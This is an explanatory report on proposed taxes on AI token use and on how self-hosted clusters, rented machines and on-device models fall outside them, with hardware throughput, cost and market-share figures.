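# Self-hosted and on-device AI as gaps in taxes on AI use

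## How a tax on AI use is collected and which use it misses

A deployment tax is based on how much people use an AI model. The best-known version is the token tax, which charges for tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. In 2026 the investor Mark Cuban, the Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow and Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo each proposed one. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) collects their plans and the objections.

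A token tax relies on the companies that sell access to models. They already count tokens to bill for them, so calculating the tax takes little extra effort. But some capable models are free to download, and anyone can run them on a private cluster of servers, a rented machine or a laptop. This practice, called self-hosting, involves no sale of tokens, so there is no seller to pay the tax.

### Models, tokens and sellers

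A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets these weights, and running the finished model to produce output is called inference. A language model splits its input into tokens, each typically a word or part of a word, and generates its answer one token at a time, with a new round of calculation for each. Because longer inputs and answers need more computing, sellers quote prices per million tokens.

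Most people use a model through an AI provider, a company that runs the model and sells access to it through an app or a programming interface (API). A closed model can only be used this way, because its developer keeps the weights private. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough memory and processing power can run a copy.

A compute provider rents out hardware and lets the customer decide what to run. One company can be both a compute provider and an AI provider, but *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper that argues for research on token taxes, does not assume that the two are the same company. The difference matters a lot for self-hosting because an AI provider has to know how many tokens it sold, while a compute provider can write a correct invoice knowing only which machines the customer had and for how long.

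### The parts of the tax

Any deployment tax needs a taxable event, a base, a rate and a collection point. The taxable event creates the tax debt and is normally the sale of inference to a customer. The base is the quantity taxed, and the rate is the charge per unit of the base. The collection point is the person or company that must calculate the tax and pay it to the government.

The tax can be based on a sum of money or a count. Irwin and colleagues use money. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the AI provider owes the government $0.10. Weinberg's surcharge is also 10% of token charges, roughly what American employers already pay in payroll taxes, according to The AI Daily Brief. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a tax of 3% of the revenue from model use.

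A count of tokens is simpler to state, but tokens are not a standard unit. Two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the language affects the count even more. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, David Friedman, a critic of the idea, says Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English for the same content, and some less widely used languages take ten to fifteen times as many. A flat charge per token would tax speakers of those languages more for the same work. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different model families, with an allowance for language.

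Choosing a collection point for convenience has an old precedent. Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, point out that the United States relied mainly on tariffs and excise taxes in its early decades because it was much easier to collect at ports and distilleries than from every person and business. Both work at the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours broad taxes at low rates, and they regard a token tax as a step back to that era. A token tax depends on few people running AI themselves, just as collecting a tax on spirits at distilleries works well only if few people distil at home.

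Taxes on AI can also be collected at other points. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) groups the taxes by who pays them. He places the token tax among those that fall on AI companies and the businesses that use their products. Other groups fall on data center operators, importers and exporters of chips, and employers.

### Cuban's fifty cents

Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax on AI tokens in a May 2026 post on X, partly to pay down the federal debt, according to Benzinga's *Mark Cuban Said He Was 'Crucified' For Backing Crypto Regulation*. Commercial AI providers would pay less than 50 cents per million tokens. BeInCrypto's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax* likens the charge to a sales tax and reports that open-source models and local inference would be exempt. According to Digital Today, Cuban wanted those exemptions to limit the burden on innovation.

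Suppose a law firm uses a commercial provider's model to review contracts and uses a million tokens in a week. The provider's billing system already counts them. At the end of the tax period, the provider multiplies the total tokens used by all its customers by the tax rate and pays the Treasury. At the 50-cent ceiling, the tax on the firm's week of contract review is 50 cents. The firm files nothing and may never see the tax as a separate line on its bill, though it will probably bear part of it through a higher price.

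Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's effective price had fallen 38% since the start of August, to 48 cents, apparently per million tokens. If OpenAI passed on all of a 50-cent tax, its average customer would pay about twice as much as before. A 10% surcharge on the same tokens would add just under 5 cents. Friedman objects to fixed charges on the grounds that token prices have been falling by a factor of about 200 a year, so a charge per token either far exceeds the price or has to keep shrinking with it.

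Cuban expected the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first. At 50 cents per million tokens, that would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year, and a lower rate would require more. He also argued that the tax would push providers to save electricity, for example by caching (storing results for reuse) and routing (sending easy requests to cheaper models), and that the savings would exceed the tax.

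Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, replied that providers already have enough reason to be efficient and that the tax would make foreign models more attractive. He also predicted that the government would build infrastructure to track all AI usage and punish people who did not report theirs. This last point is a weak objection to Cuban's version of the tax, because providers already have the usage counts and people running models at home would owe nothing. It becomes a serious objection if a government tries to tax the home use that Cuban deliberately left out.

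### Open-weight is not the same as self-hosted

The exemption for "open-source models" is ambiguous, and which AI use it leaves untaxed depends on how one reads it. Osinga, in *The end of free tokens*, distinguishes models that are closed and hosted, open and hosted, and open and local. In the second category, many companies download open-weight models, run them on their own servers and sell the output by the token, as OpenAI does with its closed models. These companies are AI providers, and an ordinary token tax applies to them.

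Latitude, the maker of a text adventure called AI Dungeon, uses large open-weight models that a company called DeepInfra runs for it, according to NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models*. DeepInfra counts the tokens and could pay a tax on them. If Latitude instead rented bare machines and ran the same models itself, the game would produce the same stories, but there would be no sale of tokens to tax.

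DeepInfra would owe the tax if Cuban meant to exempt only self-hosting, but not if he meant to exempt open-weight models wherever they run, which would be a far larger exemption. NVIDIA, which sells the chips involved and has an interest in making costs look low, puts DeepInfra's cost for one large model at 10 cents per million tokens. A tax near 50 cents would be several times that cost, so an AI provider selling a closed model at a similar price would find it very hard to compete with an exempt one. The narrower reading fits better with a tax on "commercial providers", but it makes the exemption nearly redundant, since self-hosting has no provider to tax.

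### Three routes outside the tax

An organisation can set up a private cluster by buying servers with AI chips, installing them in its own building or in a data center, and loading an open-weight model onto them. Employees then send their requests to an internal address. The organisation's chip and electricity purchases leave records, but the inference itself generates no invoice.

A customer can also rent a general-purpose machine by the hour from a compute provider and install the model itself. Sales tax or VAT often applies to the rent, but the invoice is for machine time, whether the customer uses it to run a model, forecast the weather or render a film.

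The last route is on-device inference, which is self-hosting on a phone, laptop or desktop computer. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio handle the installation. *AI Got Expensive. Now What?* explains that another, llamafile, packs the weights and the software that runs them into a single portable file. The potential taxpayer is a private person who bought the computer for other reasons and keeps no count of tokens.

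A developer's own use of models that it has not released also involves no sale, and it escapes for the same reason.

### Why the purpose of the tax decides how much the gap matters

Whether these gaps are a problem depends on what the tax is for. ITEP, an American tax research group, distinguishes taxes that spread AI's gains more fairly from taxes that address specific harms. These aims conflict in a token tax. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. The aims also lead to opposite views about business use, which includes the use of private clusters and most rented machines.

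*Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Korinek and Lockwood, has the fullest treatment of AI taxes meant to raise revenue. They want to tax AI services when households consume them and exempt AI that businesses use to make something else. This follows from a standard result in tax theory, which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. A tax on an input changes how firms produce. A firm facing a token tax may keep doing by hand what a model could do at lower real cost, leaving the economy with less output to consume or tax. A tax on the final purchase can raise the same money and leave firms free to produce in the cheapest way. The Cato Institute (2026) makes the related objection that taxing chips, power and data centers raises costs before anyone has made a final product. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* quotes a Brookings study that compares taxing AI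 computing to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

Korinek and Lockwood therefore class a token tax on final use as a consumption tax, and would collect it through existing VAT or sales tax systems with exemptions for business. They class a tax on computing hardware as a tax on productive capital, and reserve it mainly for a much later economy in which AI systems absorb most resources for purposes other than human consumption. Irwin and colleagues would also tax tokens only on final use, so no tax would be due on a chatbot that one business sells to another. They would also exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold.

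Under such a rule, business self-hosting costs the government very little. An insurance company that moves its claims processing from an API to a private cluster would have been exempt on the API as well. A company that self-hosts a model and sells the public access to it owes the tax like any other AI provider. The government does lose revenue from household use, because a student who drafts an essay with a model running on a laptop is as much a final consumer as one who pays for a chatbot subscription.

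Irwin and colleagues call self-hosting a "core issue" for their tax and describe the evader as a company that avoids APIs and hides open-source models on its own machines. This is a little odd, because their own exemption would leave much of that use untaxed anyway. The concern fits better with another aim in the same paper, to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. A token tax meant to replace lost payroll taxes, as Weinberg wants, has to cover AI use at work, since that is where AI replaces people. The same is true of the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress that would fund jobs if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A company's private cluster is a real gap in a tax of this sort.

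The gap also matters for a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax, which makes people pay for harm they impose on others. Albrecht writes in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that the tax on an activity should equal the damage that one more unit of it does to outsiders. Suppose that some use of AI agents carries an expected harm of 30 cents per million tokens, counting both the severity and the likelihood of an accident. With a tax of that amount, people run the agents only when the benefit to them exceeds the price plus the harm. Without the tax, they also run them when the benefit covers only the price, and outsiders bear the harm. Albrecht doubts that computing does net harm to outsiders. He thinks it plausible that it benefits them on balance, in which case the right policy would be a subsidy.

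If AI use causes a harm that should be taxed, that harm does not depend on who owns the hardware. A use with thirty cents of expected harm is just as harmful on a private cluster, but the self-hoster pays none of the thirty cents. The business exemption does not carry over to a tax on harm either, because an accident in the middle of a supply chain does as much damage as one anywhere else. Korinek and Lockwood's case for exempting businesses does not cover such a tax, since they say in a footnote that they leave aside taxes on the social harms and existential risks of AI.

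The argument over self-hosting and risk taxes is older than the current proposals. In *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)*, posted in April 2023, the programmer Slesinsky suggested a small tax on each API call to discourage people from running language models in a loop without supervision. He had in mind something like the Tobin tax, a proposed small charge on currency trades. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, asking what would happen with "open source software run on some college student's computer" and how anyone could check every computer in the world for a language model.

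Mowshowitz did not consider the student's computer a marginal case. He grouped it with companies using their own models and with models that call themselves, and he regarded all of these as relatively dangerous. Taxing them, he said, would require a "rather draconian monitoring regime". He also expected a fixed charge per call to backfire among those who did pay it, since they would want the most powerful model to get more out of each taxed call. He preferred to tax large training runs, which are fewer and easier to find, and mentioned a tax on graphics processors as another option.

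Slesinsky partly anticipated the point. He conceded in a footnote that running a smaller model on one's own computer was cheaper than calling GPT-4, but said such models were worse and tied up the machine. That was a fair reason not to worry much about the student in 2023, but it is much weaker now. Osinga cites the Stanford AI Index for a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, down from more than 17% two years earlier, and anyone can download the Chinese models he has in mind.

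## How models run on private clusters, rented machines and personal devices

To run a downloadable model on any hardware, someone downloads the weights, compresses them, loads them into memory and starts a program that answers requests. A hospital with its own servers does this in much the same way as a student with a gaming PC. Setups differ in how large a model they can hold, how fast they run it, and what an outsider who wanted to tax the use could find out about it.

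### From download to first answer

Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, is an example of a model designed for consumer hardware. It has about 30 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Its download page, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, is on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. The page sets out the whole procedure for running the model, and one command fetches the files. The licence lets anyone use the model without reporting anything to Meta.

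At full precision each parameter takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the whole model is about 59 GB, far more than a gaming graphics card can hold. Quantisation makes it smaller by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small groups and stores a scale factor with each group. The same 16 values can then cover a narrow range in one group and a wide range in another. Meta's smallest version takes 16.8 GB, about four and a half bits per parameter, and loses 1% in accuracy on average across 15 benchmarks. A 19.7 GB version loses 0.2%. Meta has already compressed the model, so most users skip this step.

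Loading the model requires an inference engine, which jyn (2026) describes in *tokens too cheap to meter* as software that runs a trained model on an input text using a graphics processor (GPU). Many people use a free engine called llama.cpp on personal computers, while vLLM, also free, is common on servers. The engine copies the model's weights from disk into fast memory, which on a gaming PC is the graphics card's own memory. Recent Macs have a single pool of memory that all their processors share, so they can hold much larger models than most graphics cards can.

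The engine then waits for requests at a network address. Meta's example uses 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself, so the questions and answers stay on the machine. The requests follow the format of OpenAI's API, so a user can often switch an app written for a commercial provider to a local model by changing an address in its settings.

The engine also counts tokens to detect when a conversation no longer fits in memory. Every self-hosted machine therefore holds, at least briefly, the number a tax authority would want. But only the machine's owner can see it, and the owner decides whether to keep a log.

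### Memory and speed

A simple formula gives the memory that a model needs:

> memory needed ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model needs at least about 15 GB of memory and a trillion-parameter model at least about 500 GB. Running the model takes more because the engine also stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the key-value cache, grows as the conversation gets longer. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) compares Apple's M5 Max chip with the RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory. The Mac had enough memory to load the test model with room for 64,000 tokens of context, but the card did not.

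A second formula puts a ceiling on how fast one user can get an answer:

> top speed for one user ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from memory each second. To generate a token, the processor has to read every parameter the model uses for that token. It can do the arithmetic faster than the memory can deliver the parameters, so it spends most of its time waiting.

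In a dense model, such as Muse Glimmer, every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Suppose a 30-billion-parameter model of this kind uses 3 billion parameters per token. At 4 bits per parameter, it reads 1.5 GB per token, so a machine with 400 GB/s of memory bandwidth can generate at most about 267 tokens a second. The limit for a dense model of the same size would be about 27. The mixture-of-experts model still needs as much memory as the dense one, 15 GB, because the next token may use different experts.

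Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* lists 32 billion as active, so at 4 bits per parameter a computer must read 16 GB of weights for each token. The fastest version of Apple's Mac Studio desktop has 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth and could in theory generate 75 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads. Memory is the harder constraint. The full set of weights would take up 500 GB of the 512 GB in the largest configuration, leaving about 12 GB for the cache, the operating system and everything else. For an earlier model in the family, vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking* calls for a server with eight NVIDIA H200 or H20 data-center chips.

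Real speeds fall short of the ceiling. An RTX 5090 has 1,792 GB/s of bandwidth, which would allow 107 tokens a second with the 16.8 GB version of Muse Glimmer, but Meta measured 74.9. The faster version of the M5 Max, at 614 GB/s, has a ceiling of 37, but Meta measured 26.6. Both machines reach about 70% of their ceilings, but this share varies. In tests by the review site Tom's Hardware, a Mac with twice the bandwidth of a rival machine generated 27% to 82% more tokens a second, depending on the model.

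Large servers can fall much further short of the ceiling. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes the case of GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters that reads 42 GB per token at 8 bits. A server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips has a combined bandwidth of 64 TB/s, enough for about 1,500 tokens a second. The best conventional engine reached 136 tokens a second at that precision, and a specialised one called TileRT reached 494. SemiAnalysis attribute the gap to the time a GPU spends starting and synchronising thousands of small programs.

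Speculative decoding can beat the ceiling. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens without changing the output. With Meta's drafter, Muse Glimmer runs at 233.4 tokens a second on the RTX 5090, more than twice what the formula allows, and at 50.2 on the M5 Max. Anyone estimating a person's token use from their hardware would therefore need to know which software they ran.

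The formula covers only the tokens that a model writes. Willison explains in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* that the engine can process many tokens of a prompt at once, so computing power limits reading speed. In Hardware Corner's test of a dense model with a short context, the M5 Max read 811 tokens a second and wrote 23.6, while the RTX 5090 read 2,884 and wrote 49.1. A token tax would normally count both the tokens read and the tokens written, so writing speed alone greatly understates how much taxable use a machine could produce.

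### Why a server produces so much more than a device

If eight people send requests to the same machine, batching lets the engine read the weights once and use them to produce the next token of all eight answers. The machine produces almost eight times as much while reading little more from memory than it would for one person. Adding more requests continues to bring gains until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck or the requests' caches fill the memory.

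According to SemiAnalysis, processing requests in large batches gives each user a slower response than small batches do, but serves far more users for the money. In one of its configurations, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output of each GPU from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

Batching greatly increases the number of tokens a GPU can process each second. In the largest entry in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, NVIDIA connected 288 GPUs and processed about 2.49 million tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1, or roughly 8,700 per GPU, according to The Decoder. An RTX 5090 running Muse Glimmer for one person generates 75 tokens a second. The two models read similar amounts of data per token at 4 bits, because DeepSeek-R1 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. The data center chip has four to five times the bandwidth of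 the gaming card, so batching accounts for most of the difference.

A household rarely has enough simultaneous requests to fill a batch, which is one reason hosted tokens tend to be cheaper. A company with thousands of employees can fill one, so private clusters and rented servers are much better substitutes for an AI provider than a laptop is, at least for bulk work. Because batch sizes vary, an hour of GPU time doesn't produce a fixed number of tokens.

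### Private clusters

The largest open-weight models need this kind of hardware. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put its flagship model on Hugging Face in early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits per parameter.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, is just as large. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model barely fits on one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips, and it needs sixteen B200s. On eight B300s, a single user gets 111 tokens a second, or 331 with a drafter. When the hardware serves many users at once, each chip can process more than 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, eight chips would process more than a billion tokens a day.

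Outsiders can observe the hardware far better than its use. The server's seller has a record of the purchase, and the electricity company or the data center's landlord can measure how much power it draws. Hugging Face may log a single download, even if ten thousand employees use the model. The server appears in the company's accounts, but at a cost that does not depend on use. Red Hat, which sells software for running models, gives the example of a $500,000 server with a four-year life. It costs about $10,400 a month whether it is busy or idle.

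Power draw depends on use, but it is a poor measure of how many tokens a machine produces. In SemiAnalysis' example, the same GPU can produce 200 or 5,900 tokens a second, while its power use would vary by far less than thirtyfold. Several desktop machines used different amounts of energy when Tom's Hardware gave them the same job of reading a long prompt and writing 1,024 tokens. Software updates also change the energy used per token. jyn cites measurements in which updates to the vLLM engine made it about 40% more energy-efficient in 15 months. A building's electricity meter also cannot separate inference from training or air conditioning.

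The company can count its tokens precisely. Red Hat's software records how many each person and team uses, and companies already want this information so they can divide the cost between departments. A large organisation would probably have good figures to report if a law required them, though the government would have little to check them against.

### Rented machines

A customer who rents a server with eight B200s can run GLM-5 at the speeds SemiAnalysis measured. Customers with smaller needs can rent less. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 8 bits fits on a single H100, an older NVIDIA data center chip. In principle, renting lets customers run every open-weight model without buying hardware, so it suits companies that need a large model for a few weeks or only during working hours.

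The compute provider has the customer's name and payment details, as well as the machine type and hours on its invoice. Red Hat lists separate charges for storage and for data sent out of the provider's network. It also describes a system that can process 1.44 billion tokens a day but has only 500 million to process. If the customer doubled its use to a billion tokens a day, the rent would stay the same.

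Rental hours roughly follow demand when the customer uses autoscaling, which rents more machines as traffic rises and releases them as it falls. But the number of tokens processed per hour still depends on the model, the batch size and the mix of input and output, all of which the customer chooses.

The volume of outgoing data is a poor proxy for AI use because text is very small. A token of English averages about four characters, so a million tokens come to around 4 MB, roughly the size of a phone photo. Streaming an answer live adds formatting around each token, but the customer can remove most of it by compressing the data or sending each answer in one piece. Encryption hides the content from anyone watching the connection, who can then see only the endpoints, timing and volume. A compute provider could learn more from the sensors in its own machines, such as how busy each GPU is, but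 a busy GPU is not necessarily running a language model.

### Laptops, desktops and phones

Consumer hardware in late 2026 comfortably runs models of about 30 billion parameters, and can run some much larger ones. The most capable machines are expensive, and the Mac Studio in Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* cost $12,299 with 256 GB of memory. In *Mac Studio M5 Ultra vs M3 Ultra*, Lawton (2026) tested a similar machine with Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters that takes up 109 GB. The model generated 114 tokens a second, whereas a dense model of that size could not exceed about 11 without speculative decoding.

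Cheaper hardware handles smaller models well. AIMultiple reports that, for a single user, a Mac mini with an M4 Pro chip ran GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at 46.9 tokens a second, and an RTX 5090 ran it at 205.5. Phones have much less memory and bandwidth, but a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter takes up 2 GB, which fits on a recent phone. At a bandwidth of 70 GB/s, it could generate up to 35 tokens a second.

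Enthusiasts can also combine machines, which makes it harder to distinguish a personal device from a private cluster. Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* describes linking several Mac Studio desktops by cable so that they share 1.5 TB of memory. In theory, that is just enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits. The purchases would look like a small design studio's computer order.

*The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One* gives unusually detailed figures for a home server with two RTX 5090s that runs a 27-billion-parameter model around the clock. The server takes in about 224 million tokens a day and writes about 2.25 million. The cache supplies 182 million of the input tokens because software agents repeatedly send the same long instructions and files. When the server batches eight requests together, it writes 141 tokens a second for each, or more than 1,100 in total.

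All this leaves almost no trace. The machine runs under heavy load for only 3.8 hours a day, and the electricity for those hours costs about $11 a month, roughly the same as running a two-kilowatt heater for an hour a day. The taxable total also depends heavily on whether the definition of a taxable token includes cached input. Without cached input, this household's daily use falls from about 226 million tokens to about 44 million, and an outsider could not tell which total was right.

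The download is often the only event that another party records, and download counts are hard to interpret. Hugging Face lists 521,000 downloads for the original weights in Meta's *Muse Glimmer*, and LM Studio's *Muse Glimmer* lists 250,500. Other people have also repackaged the model, and Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* offers copies at many levels of compression. A person may download several versions and use none of them, or download one and pass it to friends on a memory stick. The counts show that many people have wanted the model, but they don't measure how much anyone uses it.

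Muse Glimmer needs no network connection after it is downloaded. A laptop owner could use it every day on a remote farm, and the available evidence would be a receipt for the laptop and a 17 GB download, about the size of a video game, from months earlier.

### Setups that mix the routes

Many people combine local and hosted models. The owner of the two-card server sends difficult tasks to a larger model, GLM 5.2, through Ollama Cloud, which charges a monthly fee and measures GPU time instead of tokens. A tax per token would work as usual because Ollama Cloud is still an AI provider, but a tax on the price of tokens would need a rule for splitting up the subscription fee.

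A single task can also be split between hosted and local models. In *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026) describes using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to direct several smaller agents that run on a Mac at home. OpenAI can count the tokens that Astra reads and writes, but not those that the local agents use among themselves, even though these agents may do most of the work. Viticci also uses a phone app that sends requests to the same Mac. On a mobile network, this traffic looks much like that of a hosted chatbot, since encrypted messages go out and answers come back. But the same person owns the phone and the server, and no sale takes place.

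The label "self-hosted" is not always reliable either. Anthropic offers businesses a version of its coding agent, Claude Code, that works inside the customer's systems. The agent's files and commands stay there, but Anthropic still hosts the model, so an ordinary token tax would cover all of the agent's model use.

Some operating systems come with a model already installed. Apple introduced this arrangement in 2024, with a small model on the device and a larger one on Apple's servers for requests the small one cannot handle. The user does not choose or download the model and may not know which of the two wrote an answer. Apple can count the requests that reach its servers. It could also program its devices to report how many tokens they process locally, which no one can do for a model the user installed independently. However, the basic service is included in the price of the device, so a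 percentage tax on token sales would raise nothing from it.

Some owners of gaming PCs rent them to strangers through online marketplaces such as Vast.ai. The marketplace bills for time, as a conventional compute provider would. The owner can see that the graphics card is busy but has no reason to count tokens.

In the table below, the first row covers ordinary use through an AI provider, for comparison.

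| Route | Who could observe the use, and how | Who could count tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI provider's app or API | The provider, from accounts and invoices; network operators, from encrypted traffic to the provider | The provider, which often does so already for billing |
| Private cluster | Chip and server sellers, from the purchase; the electricity company or data center landlord, from power draw; the download site, from its logs | The organisation that runs the cluster |
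| Rented machine | The compute provider, from machine type, hours and outgoing data; the download site, from its logs | The customer; the compute provider only with access to the customer's software |
| Personal device | The download site, from its logs; the retailer, from the sale of an ordinary computer; nobody after that, if the device stays offline | The owner, if the software keeps a log |
| Phone connected to a computer at home | Network operators, from encrypted traffic between the two | The owner |
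| Hosted model directing local ones | The AI provider, for the hosted part only | The provider for the hosted part and the owner for the rest |
| Model built into an operating system | The system's developer, from device sales and from requests to its servers | The developer on its servers, and on the device if it adds reporting |
| Consumer machine rented to a stranger | The marketplace, from hours and payments; the machine's owner, from power draw and load | The renter |

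## How much use is outside the tax, and how much a tax would add

Nobody collects token counts from self-hosted machines, so estimates of how much AI use a token tax would miss must rely on indirect evidence. The most quoted figures are for open-weight models, but they mostly measure hosted use, where there is a seller to tax.

### What the usage data count

Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that passes requests from apps to the AI models their developers choose. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from less than 10% in December 2025 to 36% in July 2026 and 56% in August. The share had passed 70% by October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

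These figures don't measure self-hosting, so they don't show that most AI use is outside a token tax. According to the measurement notes in Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), the open-weight share counts four labs serving their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so each of those tokens has a seller. A company that runs a DeepSeek model on its own servers can bypass Vercel, and if it does, its use appears in neither the open-weight total nor the overall one. The 56% share would therefore be the same whether self-hosting was tiny or larger than all the use on the gateway.

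The figure is also a share of tokens, and open-weight models accounted for only 14% of spending on the gateway in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). A flat charge per token would therefore draw more than half of its revenue on this gateway from open-weight models, while a percentage tax on spending would draw about a seventh. In June, open-weight models processed 29% of the gateway's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers had one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

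OpenRouter, another gateway, publishes more detail. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens over a year and puts the open-weight share at 78% in the week of November 23. OpenRouter acknowledges that it isn't the whole market. Its total for all models in late November was about 36 trillion tokens a day. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, says it processes more than 40 trillion a day for customers' customised models alone. Lambert, who compiles data on open-model adoption, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". Fireworks' tokens are also hosted, so they can't be used to estimate how much self-hosting there is.

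Surveys come a little closer to measuring self-hosting. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. These figures count developers rather than usage, and they don't separate those who download the weights from those who call a hosted copy. But 23% named the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling as a challenge, which is mostly a problem for people who run models themselves. Many developers have evidently tried self-hosting and found it difficult.

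The only direct count comes from an internet scan for computers running Ollama, the free program for local models. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, worked on it with the scanning firm Censys. *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Home connections and large cloud companies each accounted for about a third of the machines, so the scan picked up both personal devices and rented servers. The Hacker News (2026) covered the findings in January, so they predate most of the year's growth in open-weight use.

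The home server with two RTX 5090 cards, described earlier, handles about 226 million tokens a day. If each of the 23,000 persistent machines did as much, together they would process 5.2 trillion tokens a day, about a seventh of OpenRouter's volume. This estimate is deliberately high. Most of the machines surely process far less, since the most common model size in the scan was 8 to 14 billion parameters.

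The scan undercounts self-hosting, though. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so the scan missed everyone who hadn't changed that setting. It also missed everyone who uses a different engine and nearly every private cluster behind a company firewall.

Hardware data look more promising because AI chips are expensive and a few companies make most of them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Self-hosting could account for more than the other 29%, because a customer who self-hosts on a machine rented from Amazon is using part of the 71%. The 29% also includes computing power owned by smaller cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese buyers. Most private clusters would fall under "Other", a category for which Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown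 of owners. *AI Chip Owners*, the source of Epoch AI's estimate, tracks ownership and not use, and it leaves out every Mac because Apple is not among the manufacturers it covers.

Since September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has added estimates of how much computing five leading developers use. Subtracting these from the total would still not separate self-hosters from companies like Fireworks, or inference from training.

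The evidence doesn't support even a rough range for the self-hosted share of tokens, but it does show that hosted open-weight use is very large and growing quickly. This matters for a tax because customers who buy hosted open-weight tokens could run the same models themselves, and whether they would depends mainly on cost.

### The cost of a self-hosted token

Someone who owns or rents hardware pays for time, so the cost of a token depends on how many tokens the hardware produces in that time:

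> cost per million tokens = hourly cost of hardware ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured how much this varies. He is an engineer at the insurance company GEICO but did the study independently. He rented a server with two H100 chips, at $6.98 an hour per chip, and sent it requests at seven different rates. Each request had 512 tokens of input and 256 of output.

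At one request a second, a chip running the small model Llama 3.1 8B produced about 255 tokens a second, at a cost of $7.60 per million output tokens. The cost fell to 79 cents at 10 requests a second and 31 cents at 100, a 24-fold difference with the same chip and model. For another model the difference was 36-fold, the largest in the study.

The lowest costs come with long waits. At 100 requests a second, the typical user waited more than two and a half seconds for the first token. Patil calculates that a company promising fast responses could serve only about 25 requests a second, at 37 cents per million output tokens. He tested without caching or speculative decoding, so a well-run server should do better than these figures.

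In Patil's tests, the model processed two input tokens for each output token, so a tax of 50 cents per million tokens on both would come to $1.50 per million output tokens. That is almost five times the cost of running the small model at full load.

Large models need a more expensive machine. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of the cost of reasoning models, puts the cost of a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance, or about $23 an hour. If the server runs Kimi K3 for many users at 2,000 tokens a second per chip, it processes about 58 million tokens an hour, and each million costs 40 cents. At a quarter of that load, each million costs $1.60.

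### Whose break-even point a tax moves

A company deciding between a provider and its own server can work out how busy the server would have to be to pay for itself:

> break-even utilisation = cost per million tokens at full load ÷ (provider's price per million tokens + tax)

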